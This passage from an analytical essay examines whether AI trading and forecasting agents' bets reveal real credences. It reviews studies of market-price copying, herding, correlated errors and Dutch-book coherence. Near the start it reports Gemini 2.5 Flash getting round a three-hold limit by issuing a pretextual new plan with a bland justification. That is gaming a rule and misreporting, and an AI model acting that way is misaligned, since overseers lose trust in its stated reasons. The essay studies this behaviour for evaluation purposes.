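In Nof1's early runs, the models traded constantly for tiny gains, which the fees wiped out. Nof1 therefore told them to make fewer, larger trades with explicit exit plans, and to match position size to their confidence score. Any link between size and score in the contest may partly reflect this instruction. A tester could check by removing it.

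A rule can also produce actions that have little to do with the market. In one test, Nof1 limited Gemini 2.5 Flash to three "hold" decisions in a row. The model's private reasoning included complaints about the limit. It then issued a new trading plan with a bland justification and went back to holding. An observer would have seen a change of plan, but its only purpose was to let the model keep holding.

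### Does the design matter more than the model?

Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, compared scaffolds and models. Their Agent Market Arena combined four scaffolds with five models and gave every combination the same daily news and prices. Each combination traded Tesla and BioMarin shares, bitcoin and ether with simulated money from August 1 to September 30, 2025. The scaffolds ranged from InvestorAgent, a single agent with a memory, to HedgeFundAgent, in which sixteen specialised agents reported to two managers.

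Qian and colleagues conclude that the design matters more than the model, and their Tesla results seem to support this. The best and worst designs for a given model were 58 percentage points apart on average, compared with 30 points between the best and worst models for a given design.

Much of that difference comes from HedgeFundAgent, which lost 29.15% on Tesla with all five models and also had identical results across models on the other three assets. Qian and colleagues suggest that combining many agents' signals reduces the influence of any one model. That could make the results similar, but it is unlikely to make them match to two decimal places on four assets over two months. Fixed rules or a fault in the program are more plausible explanations. If either is correct, HedgeFundAgent's persistent bets on falling prices are not evidence of what the models expected.

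Excluding HedgeFundAgent, the average gaps on Tesla are 42 points between designs and 40 between models. The design may still matter more, because the best and worst of five models will tend to be further apart than the best and worst of three designs. TradeAgent, another design with several specialised roles, lost 38.7% on Tesla with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. So the model can matter a great deal in one design and not at all in another.

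The scoring may also have misrepresented some choices. The models could buy, sell or hold. The paper describes "hold" as keeping the current position, but its formula for the daily return gives "hold" a return of zero. Under that formula, a model that bought Tesla on Monday and chose "hold" on Tuesday would have earned nothing if the stock rose that day.

*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) kept more of the scaffold constant. It tested newer models with simulated money for a month in April and May 2026, using a basic scaffold and versions that each added or changed one feature. Splitting the work between a manager and specialised agents raised DeepSeek-V3.2's return by 3.7 points and lowered Qwen3-Max's by 4.4. Adding a memory raised Grok 4.20's return by 2.9 points and lowered Qwen3-Max's by 6.5. These differences could easily be chance, since repeat runs of one model in Wang's stock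 test had returns that differed by about as much.

Zhao and colleagues' test of rules is more informative because it doesn't depend on the return. One version put strict trading limits in the prompt instead of enforcing them in code. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 89% of the checks on these limits, GPT-5.4 passed 68%, and Qwen passed 61%. The models often exceeded the limit on holdings in any one asset because they added up their existing holdings and new orders incorrectly. An unusually large position might therefore reflect an arithmetic mistake rather than strong belief.

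### Whose credence is it?

If a trade expresses a credence, that credence could belong to the model, to a single run of it, or to the whole system, including its notes and rules.

The main reason to attribute the bet to the model is that some tendencies persist when everything else changes. Claude's reluctance to go short, for example, carried over from cryptocurrencies to shares. All the models in each contest had the same scaffold, so the scaffold can't explain why Claude differed from the others. People who use Claude for other tasks would also want to know about tendencies they can expect to see again.

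A model trained months ago has no particular credence about tomorrow's temperature in New York, but it may tend to answer 70% after reading a certain weather forecast. That tendency would be a conditional credence, a degree of belief given some evidence. Someone can infer it from a trade only if they know what evidence the model was given.

A single run reads the forecast, compares it with the price and writes the order, so it seems natural to attribute a credence about tomorrow's weather to that run. If two runs with the same prompt disagree, they could count as two forecasters with different opinions. But runs are short. Claude made each of its 443 decisions to keep its Bitcoin position in a separate run, so no single run held a belief overnight, even though the account kept the position open.

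The system as a whole lasts longer than a single run of the model, and it keeps the money, the open positions and any notes from earlier runs. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 stored only one note in a month but searched its memory 332 times, repeatedly reusing the same lesson. A person who relies on a diary still has their beliefs when it is closed, and a system's notes might play a similar part. In Agha's bot, the corrected probability, which was also the more accurate one, existed only in the system as a whole.

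Agha's 300 default bets are the clearest problem for this view. The system bet as if it had a credence of 0.5 in each event, but no part of it had weighed any evidence about those events. If a credence has to be a fairly stable state that responds to evidence, the system had no credences in those events, however consistently it bet. It could still have had credences in the events for which the model gave a real estimate.

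For a rule-run agent, the bet belongs to the system, and the stated probability is better evidence about the model. For a model-run agent, it is most defensible to attribute the credence to the run together with the information in its prompt. Attributing it to the model itself requires evidence from more than one scaffold. A tester could give the model the same facts about an event in several scaffolds and find the price at which it stops buying Yes in each. If that price stays near 70 cents when the notes, the wording and the sizing rules change, the credence is plausibly the model's. If the price moves whenever the notes change, the credence belongs to a system that includes the notes.

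## Copying the market and copying each other

Suppose six agents, each running a different model, buy Yes on the same event at 60 cents. They may have reached the same view independently, or each may have seen the market price and moved its estimate towards it, or seen the others' opinions or results. Models trained on similar text might also make the same mistakes without any contact.

### How much weight a model gives the price

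Let m be the market price, s the probability the model would reach on its own, and w the weight it gives the price. If the model averages the two, its credence is

p = w × m + (1 − w) × s

If the model's own estimate s is 0.80, the market price m is 0.60 and the weight w on the price is 0.75, the model's credence is 0.65. Its edge is then 5 cents, compared with 20 cents if it used its own estimate alone, and the full Kelly bet falls from 50% of the account to 12.5%. The model still buys Yes. Without fees, it would do so at any weight below 1, but with a fee of 2 cents it stops buying once the weight reaches 0.9.

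Copying the price therefore makes the agents' probabilities more alike, but it can't by itself lead all six to buy Yes. Each agent buys Yes only if its own estimate is above the price, so something else has to explain why all six estimates are higher than the price.

Moving towards the price is often sensible, because the price reflects what many other traders know. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, estimates how far to move by finding the weighted combination of the system's forecasts and market prices that best fits the outcomes. In busy markets, the price was more accurate than the system, but a combination that gave the system about a third of the weight was more accurate than either alone. On the ForecastBench questions, the system was more accurate than the price, and adding the price did not improve its forecasts.

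A model that gives the price two-thirds of the weight in a busy market may therefore be forecasting well. The resulting probability is a real credence if it guides what the model does. But it is weak evidence of what the model worked out for itself, since a model that started at 0.80 and moved to 0.65 because of the price would place the same bet as one that ignored the price and reached 0.65 alone.

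### Showing and hiding the price

Prophet Arena, a test of AI forecasting that takes its questions from Kalshi, normally gives every model the same news summaries and market prices. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts for 100 events made with both, with only one, and with neither. The models' average Brier scores were best with both and worst with neither. With prices alone, the models did only slightly worse than with both, though the quality of their forecasts varied more.

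The market price also helps a great deal in other tests. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tests its own forecasting system with and without the price, and calls the price the most powerful single input for market questions. Adding news to the price doesn't always help much. In *ForecastBench* (2024), GPT-4o had an overall Brier score of 0.130 with market prices and 0.137 with prices and news, a difference well within the margin of error.

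A large benefit from seeing the price doesn't show how closely the models follow it. Yang and colleagues also plotted forecasts against prices and found that most models stayed close to the market but gave less extreme probabilities. Llama 4 Scout, for example, rarely came near certainty even when the market did. Models that averaged their own estimates with the price would produce this pattern if those estimates were more cautious than the price. But the plots include only contracts that paid out, so a model that gave every contract a probability slightly below the price would produce the same pattern.

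A model can stay near the market price and still disagree with it. Kalshi's prices gave Real Madrid about a 74% chance of beating Al Hilal in a football match. GPT-4o estimated 70%, and its output stated that it had "adjusted the probabilities slightly" because of Madrid's line-up problems and new coach. Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated 79%. Both estimates were within five points of the price, but the two models would have taken opposite sides of a bet on Madrid.

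Models sometimes differ much more. The University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* reports that Prophet Arena's models gave probabilities from 35% to 75% that AI regulation would become US federal law before 2026. If each model averaged the same market price with its own estimate, and all gave the price the same weight, that weight was at most 0.6. With a higher weight, their forecasts would have been less than 40 points apart even if one model's own estimate was 0% and another's was 100%.

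Forecasts that track the price can also make a model look skilled. Yang and colleagues scored forecasts on 1,367 events, and GPT-5 had the best Brier score, 0.184. A program that only repeated the market's probability scored 0.187 and came third out of 24 entries.

A model that isn't shown the exchange's price may still learn what bettors think from the news. The news summaries for the Madrid match included several pages of betting odds. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four AI assistants with web search forecast all 104 matches and place simulated bets. Each assistant's probabilities correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by the odds. Claude Opus 4.8 cited the odds in every forecast, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cited them in only 12%. Gemini may have read the odds without mentioning them, picked them up from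 match previews, or reached similar numbers from the teams' form.

Although Claude's forecasts were close to the market's, 58% of its bets were on something other than the favourite. Such bets needn't involve much disagreement with the market, though Ding and colleagues describe them as betting against it. Someone who gives an underdog a 25% chance when the odds imply 20% should back it, even though by either estimate it will probably lose.

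In *TruthTensor*, Shahabi, Graham and Isah (2026) used market probabilities as the standard for judging models. They set out to measure how well eight models imitated human forecasters, running them on live Polymarket prices from December 12, 2025 to January 10, 2026 and recording 876,567 decisions. The paper lists distance from the market's probability among its measures but doesn't report that distance for any model.

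Even with those figures, TruthTensor would be a poor test of whether models follow the market of their own accord, because its prompt encouraged them to. The prompt showed them the prices and told them to minimise "excess volatility", the change in their own probability minus the change in the price. A model that went from 50% to 70% while the price rose from 50 to 55 cents would have an excess of 15 points, while one that followed the price exactly would have none. The prompt also suggested, as one strategy, that models bias their probabilities in the direction the price was moving.

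All eight models still lost money, between $37 and $195 per agent from a starting balance of $6,000. The prompt kept every bet between $100 and $200, so bet sizes are weak evidence of how strongly the models disagreed with the market.

The test described earlier, which changes only the displayed price, would directly measure the weight the model gives the market. The model in the first example has a credence of 0.65 when it sees a price of 60 cents and 0.50 when it sees 40. A 20-cent change in the price moves its credence by 15 points, so the weight is 0.75. The price at which the model stops buying would not reveal this, because it is 80 cents, the model's own estimate, for any weight below 1. The tester would have to keep betting odds out of the search results and avoid prices so implausible that the model gives them less weight than usual.

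### Following other traders

An agent that can see its rivals may copy them, as could have happened in Alpha Arena's Situational Awareness mode. In the laboratory, though, models seem to follow the crowd less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve study, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models. In these experiments, an investor must decide whether to trust private information or follow the market's trend. The models relied mostly on their private information and made more rational decisions than human participants did.

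When Hansen and Lee explicitly guided the models to maximise profit, however, the models herded when following others was the best choice. Alpha Arena also told its models to make as much profit as possible, so the finding that models herd less than people may not apply there. This kind of herding can be as reasonable as deferring to a price, and it can produce a real credence that reflects little of the model's own analysis.

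Models may also respond differently to trades than to written opinions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* contrasts the Federal Reserve's results with those of Fin-Bias, a study in which models copied analysts' ratings from their prompts. The survey says that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets. *Dissecting AI Trading* found that changing the prompt's instructions could strengthen or weaken the habits that cause price bubbles.

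Traders can behave alike without copying each other. If every trader calculates the same value for an asset and ignores the others, they will all buy when the price is below that value. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), models traded in a type of experimental market where people tend to produce bubbles and crashes. The models generally kept prices near the asset's underlying value, but their final portfolios were more similar to one another than people's were.

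To test whether agents copy each other, a tester could run each agent with and without showing it its rivals' positions, keeping the market data the same. Some runs should show invented positions, because real ones may contain useful information. If the agent follows the invented ones too, it is responding to the apparent opinions of others. A longer test could feed each agent's decisions back to the others. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) explains that without such a loop, influence doesn't necessarily lead to a cascade. Prediction Arena's models had little opportunity to influence each other through the market, because their positions were too small to move prices much.

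### The same mistakes without contact

When several assistants wrongly predict the same real event, this is unreliable evidence that their probabilities were wrong in the same way. In the World Cup study, all four assistants picked the same most likely result in 96 of the 104 matches. Ding and colleagues list eight matches that all four got wrong, but the list seems to cover only the knockout matches, since the accuracy figures imply at least 28 in the whole tournament. If the assistants' failures had been independent, all four would have missed only about one match. But they had all backed the favourite in the eight listed matches, as a perfect forecaster might have done, and an upset doesn't show that the favourite's probability was too high.

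Questions with known answers avoid this problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed two collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models and the other from 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second. Random wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, and so did models from the same company.

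The 60% is a rate of agreement, not a correlation of 0.6. Random answers would agree 33% of the time, so the models were 27 percentage points above chance out of a possible 67, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.4. Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong answers would tempt anyone.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and measured the models' errors against human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. This figure may be too high, because an odd human rating makes every model appear to err in the same direction.

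The closest evidence on trading comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. It then compared the part of each model's trades that this gap didn't explain. These remainders were more alike among more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. The remainders aren't necessarily mistakes, because the scenarios also varied price trends and analysts' views, and several models might sensibly respond to those in the same way.

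### Why six agents are not six witnesses

If the errors of N agents each have variance σ², and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Ross and colleagues use this formula to show that adding agents reduces only the first part. With n independent agents, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of witnesses:

n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

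Six agents with a pairwise correlation of 0.6 count as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.6) = 1.5 independent agents, and a thousand would count as fewer than 1.7.

| Correlation between errors | Six agents count as |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.48 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

The correlation of 0.48 comes from the trading scenarios. Ross and colleagues found that one model's unexplained behaviour had a variance of 0.021, and that averaging over any number of models couldn't reduce this below 0.010. The correlation is the second number divided by the first.

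Copying the market price can by itself produce a correlation of 0.9 between models' errors. Suppose that six models' own estimates and the market price all have independent errors of the same variance, and that each model gives the price a weight of 0.75 and its own estimate a weight of 0.25. Taking that variance as 1, the price contributes 0.75² = 0.5625 to the variance of each model's error, and the model's own estimate contributes 0.25² = 0.0625. The shared part is 90% of the total, so the six models together provide little more evidence than one of them would, although each may have a real credence.

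The correlation has to be between errors, not between forecasts. Two excellent forecasters would give similar probabilities because they were both nearly right.

Shared information can cause shared errors too. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues gave agents commentary falsely claiming that the displayed estimate of an asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. With neutral commentary, every order pushed the price towards the true value. With the false commentary, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using models from different companies wouldn't remove this kind of agreement if they all read the same commentary.

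A tester could measure the mistakes that come from the models themselves by keeping the agents apart, hiding the price, giving them separately gathered news, and correlating their errors over many settled events. Human forecasts of the same events would help show how much of the correlation came from surprising outcomes. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had measured even the simpler correlation between agents' positions in live trading. A researcher could calculate that correlation for six models from Prediction Arena's records, but all six saw Kalshi's prices before they bet.

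## Whether the bets fit together and match what the model says

Suppose an exchange sells three contracts on tomorrow's highest temperature in New York: below 50 degrees, 50 to 54, and 55 or above. Exactly one of them will pay $1. In a single turn, an agent buys one of each, at 40, 38 and 30 cents with fees included. By the price rule, it gives the three ranges probabilities of at least 0.40, 0.38 and 0.30. These add up to at least 1.08, but coherent credences would add up to exactly 1. The agent also loses 8 cents whatever the temperature, because it paid $1.08 for a set of contracts that will pay $1.

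The agent's bets could also conflict with what it says. For example, it might write that a high of 55 or above has a 20% chance and then pay 30 cents for a contract on that outcome. A tester can check whether the bets conflict with each other using only the trading record, before the outcome is known. Checking whether they match what the agent says also requires its stated probabilities.

### Checking a trading record

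In practice, agents rarely buy the same number of each contract. If the agent bought 100, 80 and 50 of the three contracts, it holds 50 complete sets, which together are certain to lose $4. The other 50 contracts on the first range and 30 on the second are ordinary bets.

An agent's bets can also be inconsistent when the contracts don't cover every outcome. Suppose the agent pays 62 cents for Yes on "above 55 degrees" and 45 cents for No on "above 50 degrees". It seems to give a high above 55 at least a 62% chance and a high above 50 at most a 55% chance, even though any temperature above 55 is also above 50. Together the two contracts cost $1.07 and pay at most $1.

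To check any number of linked bets, an analyst lists the outcomes that the contracts distinguish and gives each an unknown probability. These probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1. Each trade then adds a condition:

- If the agent bought Yes at a total cost of q, the outcomes in which Yes pays must have a combined probability of at least q.
- If it bought No at a total cost of r, those same outcomes must have a combined probability of at most 1 − r.

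These conditions are all linear, so a standard computer program can either find probabilities that satisfy them or show that none exist. If none exist, some combination of the trades is certain to lose money. The program can also measure how inconsistent the trades are by finding the smallest discount that, applied to every contract, would make them consistent. For the three temperature ranges, this discount is 2.67 cents, a third of the 8-cent loss.

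This check, unlike the price rule for a single trade, doesn't depend on the agent's attitude to risk. A Kelly bettor may reasonably break the price rule to insure a larger bet. But an agent that holds a losing set of trades to settlement would have had more money in every outcome without it. Neither caution nor an outside stake can justify that if the agent wants more money and chose the trades together.

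Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. An agent that buys one contract per event can't fail, however confused its credences are. Incoherent probabilities can also lead to bets that fit together. FutureSearch's system gave two rivals for the same Senate nomination chances that added up to 110%. But someone who gave each of them a 50% chance could sensibly have made both of its bets.

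The published accounts of Alpha Arena, Prediction Arena and Raven-Agent don't report a check of this kind. Prediction Arena's Kalshi records would suit it best, because so many of the bets were on the weather in the same few cities.

### Trades made at different times

An agent can also end up with all three temperature contracts without ever being incoherent. It might buy "below 50" in the morning, "50 to 54" after a warmer forecast at noon, and "55 or above" after a still warmer one at three o'clock. Each purchase may have been reasonable when the agent made it. The set still loses 8 cents, but the loss comes from the agent changing its mind in response to new forecasts.

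Closing a position at a loss can look the same, because on Kalshi it means buying the opposite contract. An agent that bought Yes at 40 cents and got out by buying No at 65 has paid $1.05 for a pair worth $1. An analyst should therefore remove such exits, then compare only trades the agent made without receiving new information in between, such as those from a single turn. In Prediction Arena, this might leave little to check, since even Claude, the most active trader on Kalshi, averaged about one trade per turn.

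The rule for how credences should change over time constrains what the agent expects to think later. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, call a forecaster coherent if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after the next piece of evidence. Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance to a high temperature above 50 degrees and thinks the next forecast is equally likely to be warm or cool. If its credence would move to 80% after a warm forecast and 40% after a cool one, the average is 60% and the agent is coherent. If its credence would move to 80% or 60% instead, the average is 70%, so its current credence should be 70%.

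A bookmaker who knew about the second agent's habit could exploit it by betting before and after the forecast. Reason and colleagues calculate the largest sure loss under their betting rules as D/(1 + D) of the agent's starting money, where D is the gap between the two predictions. For a gap of 0.10, that is about 9%. They didn't study language models that trade. A trading record would be a poor test for this fault because it contains only the forecast that arrived. A tester could instead show a model several invented forecasts and weight its answers by the probability it had assigned to each forecast.

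### Dutch books from stated probabilities

Stated probabilities allow a much stricter test of coherence than trades do, because a trade gives only a range for the model's probability rather than a single number. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied this test to 15 models. The "profits" in their paper measure incoherence, not money anyone made, because nobody could trade at the models' probabilities.

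Andrews and Sarkar showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day's return, which they divided into four ranges. Combining the ranges in every possible way gives 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as "up" or "not in the lowest range". The model gave a probability for each event in a separate conversation, for 100 combinations of stock and date. They then calculated the measure Andrews had proposed, an opponent's largest guaranteed profit, per $1 contract bought or sold.

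In one case, a model gave a small fall a probability of 0.4000, a small rise 0.3833, and either of the two 0.8167. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833, which is 0.0334 too low. An opponent could buy the two separate contracts from the model and sell it the combined one, for a guaranteed profit of about 1.1 cents on each of the three contracts. By a mathematical result called duality, even the closest coherent set of probabilities must differ from at least one of the model's answers by the same amount, about 1.1 percentage points.

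The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per contract for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with published weights, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but more coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

They ran further tests on GPT-OSS-120B. Adding a company headline made its answers less coherent, and so did mentioning that the person asking had 10% of their savings in the company, or that their phone battery was at 70%. Asking about two stocks together also increased the guaranteed profit. These results come from one model and one kind of question, but live trading agents also read headlines, see their own holdings and bet on related assets.

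Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found much the same with questions about real events from ForecastBench. They tested three models for three faults: giving different probabilities to the same event in different words, giving probabilities that don't add up to 1, and giving a broad event a lower probability than a narrower one it includes. When each question had its own conversation, most combinations of model and fault showed the fault in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions shared one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. These shares don't show how large the inconsistencies were.

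An agent that starts afresh for every decision, as the models in Alpha Arena did, is closer to the separate conversations. If it bets on one temperature range now and another an hour later, the two estimates need not be consistent unless the scaffold shows the model its earlier one. Showing it all the ranges together, with its earlier probabilities, would probably help, but any coherence would then be due to the scaffold as much as to the model.

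Random variation between answers can also cause incoherence. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that when a model judges the same event repeatedly, its answers vary most for mid-range probabilities, as people's do. Such variation doesn't explain the results for GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that leading models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question again, but models given extra training on a narrow task often do. This could matter for Nof1, which plans to build its own trading models.

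### Bets against the model's own forecast

The most direct way to test whether a model's bets match its beliefs is to ask it for a probability, offer it a bet on the same event, and see which side it takes. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models this way, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using an imaginary $100 for the bets.

The experiment began with a coin toss to check that the models understood the task. The market put heads at 25% or 75%, and the instructions described the coin as fair. At 25%, a bettor who cares only about average profit should put the whole $100 on heads, and a Kelly bettor should bet a third of it. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount every time. Six of the seven models always chose the right side, while Gemma 2 9B chose the wrong side in two of four cases.

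The models did much worse on real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Pal and colleagues measured each model's belief both by asking for a probability and by calculating one from how strongly the model favoured "true" over "false" as its next word. Then they showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model bet on the side favoured by its own probability more than 79% of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models chose the wrong side more often than not.

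The models saw the market's probability only when they bet, so their estimates may have moved towards it. But moving part of the way can't explain a bet on the wrong side, because it doesn't change which side a model should take.

A more likely explanation is that some models bet on whichever outcome they gave the higher probability and ignored the price. Suppose a model gives an event a 30% chance and Yes costs 10 cents. It should buy Yes, but if it ignores the price, it will buy No. If its probabilities are usually less extreme than the market's, as they were for most models in Prophet Arena, this mistake will put it on the wrong side most of the time. It would also explain why each model usually chose the same side whether Pal and colleagues told it to maximise average profit or to bet like a Kelly bettor. Newer models may no longer make this mistake, since more than half of Claude Opus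 4.8's simulated World Cup bets were not on the favourite.

Pal and colleagues offer two broader explanations and think both are probably partly true. Their measures of belief may miss whatever guides the bet, or the models may have no fixed level of confidence to measure. Better calibration didn't reliably make the models' actions match their confidence more closely. The mismatch also appeared outside betting, as when models unsure of an answer failed to use a search tool that would have provided it.

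*Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of a chess-like game with hidden information, found that a model's stated belief and its move can disagree even at the moment it acts. So asking for the belief and the action in separate conversations, where the model could reason differently, is not the only possible cause of a mismatch.

### When an action reveals more than the stated probability

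A model can place every bet on the side its stated probability favors and still leave something out of that probability. Suppose an agent gives each of 200 events a 70% chance when a Yes contract costs 60 cents. It buys Yes on 100 of the events and declines the other 100. Of the events it bets on, 80 happen, and of those it declines, 60 happen. Its stated probability is perfectly calibrated, because 140 of the 200 events happen. But its choices separate the likelier events from the less likely ones, so something more than the stated 70% is guiding them.

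Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turned this idea into a test. If a stated probability is the agent's whole belief about an event, the agent's action shouldn't help predict the outcome once an observer knows that probability. They prove that this holds for a wide class of roughly rational agents, whatever the agents' goals and even if their choices are partly random. This makes the test useful for trading, where nobody knows how cautious a model is. The analyst has to compare decisions made at the same price, because the price affects whether a bet is worth making.

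They also required that actions follow beliefs. As the stated probability of an illness rises, the model should move towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. A model that stated random probabilities and acted at random would pass the first test but fail this one.

Yamin and colleagues applied both tests to GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on four medical tasks in which the models could diagnose an illness, rule it out or decline to decide. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the action contained information about the patient's condition that the stated probability lacked. Knowing the action reduced the error in predicting the condition by about 15% on average for Llama and by a modest 5% to 6% for the stronger models. The models' actions generally followed their stated probabilities, with one clear violation, by Llama on the fever task.

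The extra information may come from running the model twice rather than from something it knew and didn't report. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the action in separate conversations, and the two runs might have interpreted the evidence differently. The action would then reflect a second estimate, and two estimates usually predict better than one, even if each run acts exactly on its own belief.

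Passing both tests wouldn't prove that the stated probability was the model's real belief. It would show only that the model behaved like a rational agent with that belief, which a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs might also do. Acting on stated probabilities also doesn't make them coherent. When Yamin and colleagues checked whether each model's probabilities agreed with one another, the models that did well on the other tests weren't necessarily the most consistent.

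### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) assume that each of a model's answers is a noisy sign of one hidden number, rather than the model's belief itself. They estimate that number from some of the answers and test whether it predicts the rest.

They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. Each case had 16 separate prompts, of which three asked how likely the event was and 13 asked for a decision. Four of the decisions were bets that lost one point if the event didn't happen and gained 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if it did. Accepting the 2-point bet is like buying a $1 contract for 33 cents, and it makes sense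 for anyone who gives the event more than a one-in-three chance and cares only about the average score. Eight other prompts posed equivalent choices by stating either a required probability or the penalties for two kinds of mistake.

For the strongest models, the hidden number predicted the other answers well. It ranked two cases with different answers correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. These results are much more favorable to stated probabilities than Pal and colleagues' results. The newer models are probably part of the reason, since the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study were far less predictable.

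The weaker models also often required a higher probability when a choice was framed as a bet. Suppose a model screens a patient for kidney disease whenever it gives the disease at least a 33% chance, but accepts the equivalent bet only at 45%. If it declines the bet, an observer applying the price rule will conclude that its credence is below 33%, when it could be as high as 45%. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could justify the difference. The difference largely disappeared in the strongest models, so their refusals to bet are better evidence of what they believe. However, none of the bets corresponds to a price above 33 cents, so the study doesn't show how the models treat bets on favourites.

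Smolin and Wilder also examined whether a model's beliefs stay the same from one run to the next. They had two models reason about a case several times without naming a probability, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Beliefs inferred from one run still helped to predict choices in another, but usually less well than beliefs inferred from the same run. Two trades by the same model on the same evidence could therefore reflect somewhat different credences.

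### Is predicting behaviour enough?

Under the philosophical view called interpretationism, these results come close to settling whether the strongest models have beliefs about such cases. Smolin and Wilder use a definition from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who say that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. The definition doesn't require anything further to happen inside the system.

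The definition would be empty if an interpreter could choose the desires freely, because any agent looks rational if we assume that it wanted to do exactly what it did in each case. Yamin and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the agent's desires depend only on its action and the outcome, not on the details of the case. Smolin and Wilder require that a stronger belief in an event never make the model less likely to act on it. Their predictions for the best models also held for kinds of prompts and areas that they had left out when fitting their statistical model, which would be surprising if they had only found a flexible way to describe the data.

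Much simpler systems could pass the same test. A short program could calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease from age, weight and blood pressure, and answer all 16 prompts from that number. This one hidden number would predict its answers perfectly, but the program would seem to have no more beliefs than the ten-line script that bought every contract below 60 cents. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their predictions and still deny that the models have beliefs. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) raises the same issue about an earlier test, in which models gave logically consistent answers: whether consistency is evidence of belief depends on whether one accepts answering questions as a measure of belief.

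An interpretationist could reply that the program has a belief, though a very limited one, or could say that belief requires more. Someone who believes that a patient is ill will recommend different treatment, explain the situation differently to the family and be surprised by a healthy test result, whereas the program can only answer its 16 prompts. A language model could be tested on all of these, but Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions about yes-or-no events, so it isn't yet clear how far the predictions extend. The imaginary Zen monk raises the opposite problem, because he has beliefs that no behaviour reveals.

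The objection matters less to someone who only wants to predict what a model will do. If a model that states 70% reliably buys at 60 cents and refuses at 80, the stated probability is useful whether or not it counts as a belief.

### Training models to act on their probabilities

Models can also be trained to make choices that match their probabilities. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models 200 cases from areas such as finance and medicine. They described each decision in eight ways, including as a bet and as a trade, and varied the penalties for being wrong.

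When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models. When the models answered directly, mentioning the stakes also changed the probabilities they gave, by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. A small model may therefore give a different probability in a neutral conversation than it would with money at stake, even if the evidence is the same.

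The researchers then trained each model to keep its original probability and choose the action that followed from it. They never gave the models the correct outcomes, so the training aimed at consistency rather than accuracy. All six models became more consistent, including on subjects they hadn't trained on. The improvement carried over less well to new ways of describing the decision. When the training left out a whole class of descriptions, such as betting and trading together, models that answered directly still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of cases.

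If a developer trains a trading model in this way, any match between its bets and its stated probabilities will be partly due to the training. That needn't make the credences less real, since people also learn to bet sensibly. But a belief the model already held would no longer be the only possible explanation for the match.

### From controlled tests to live accounts

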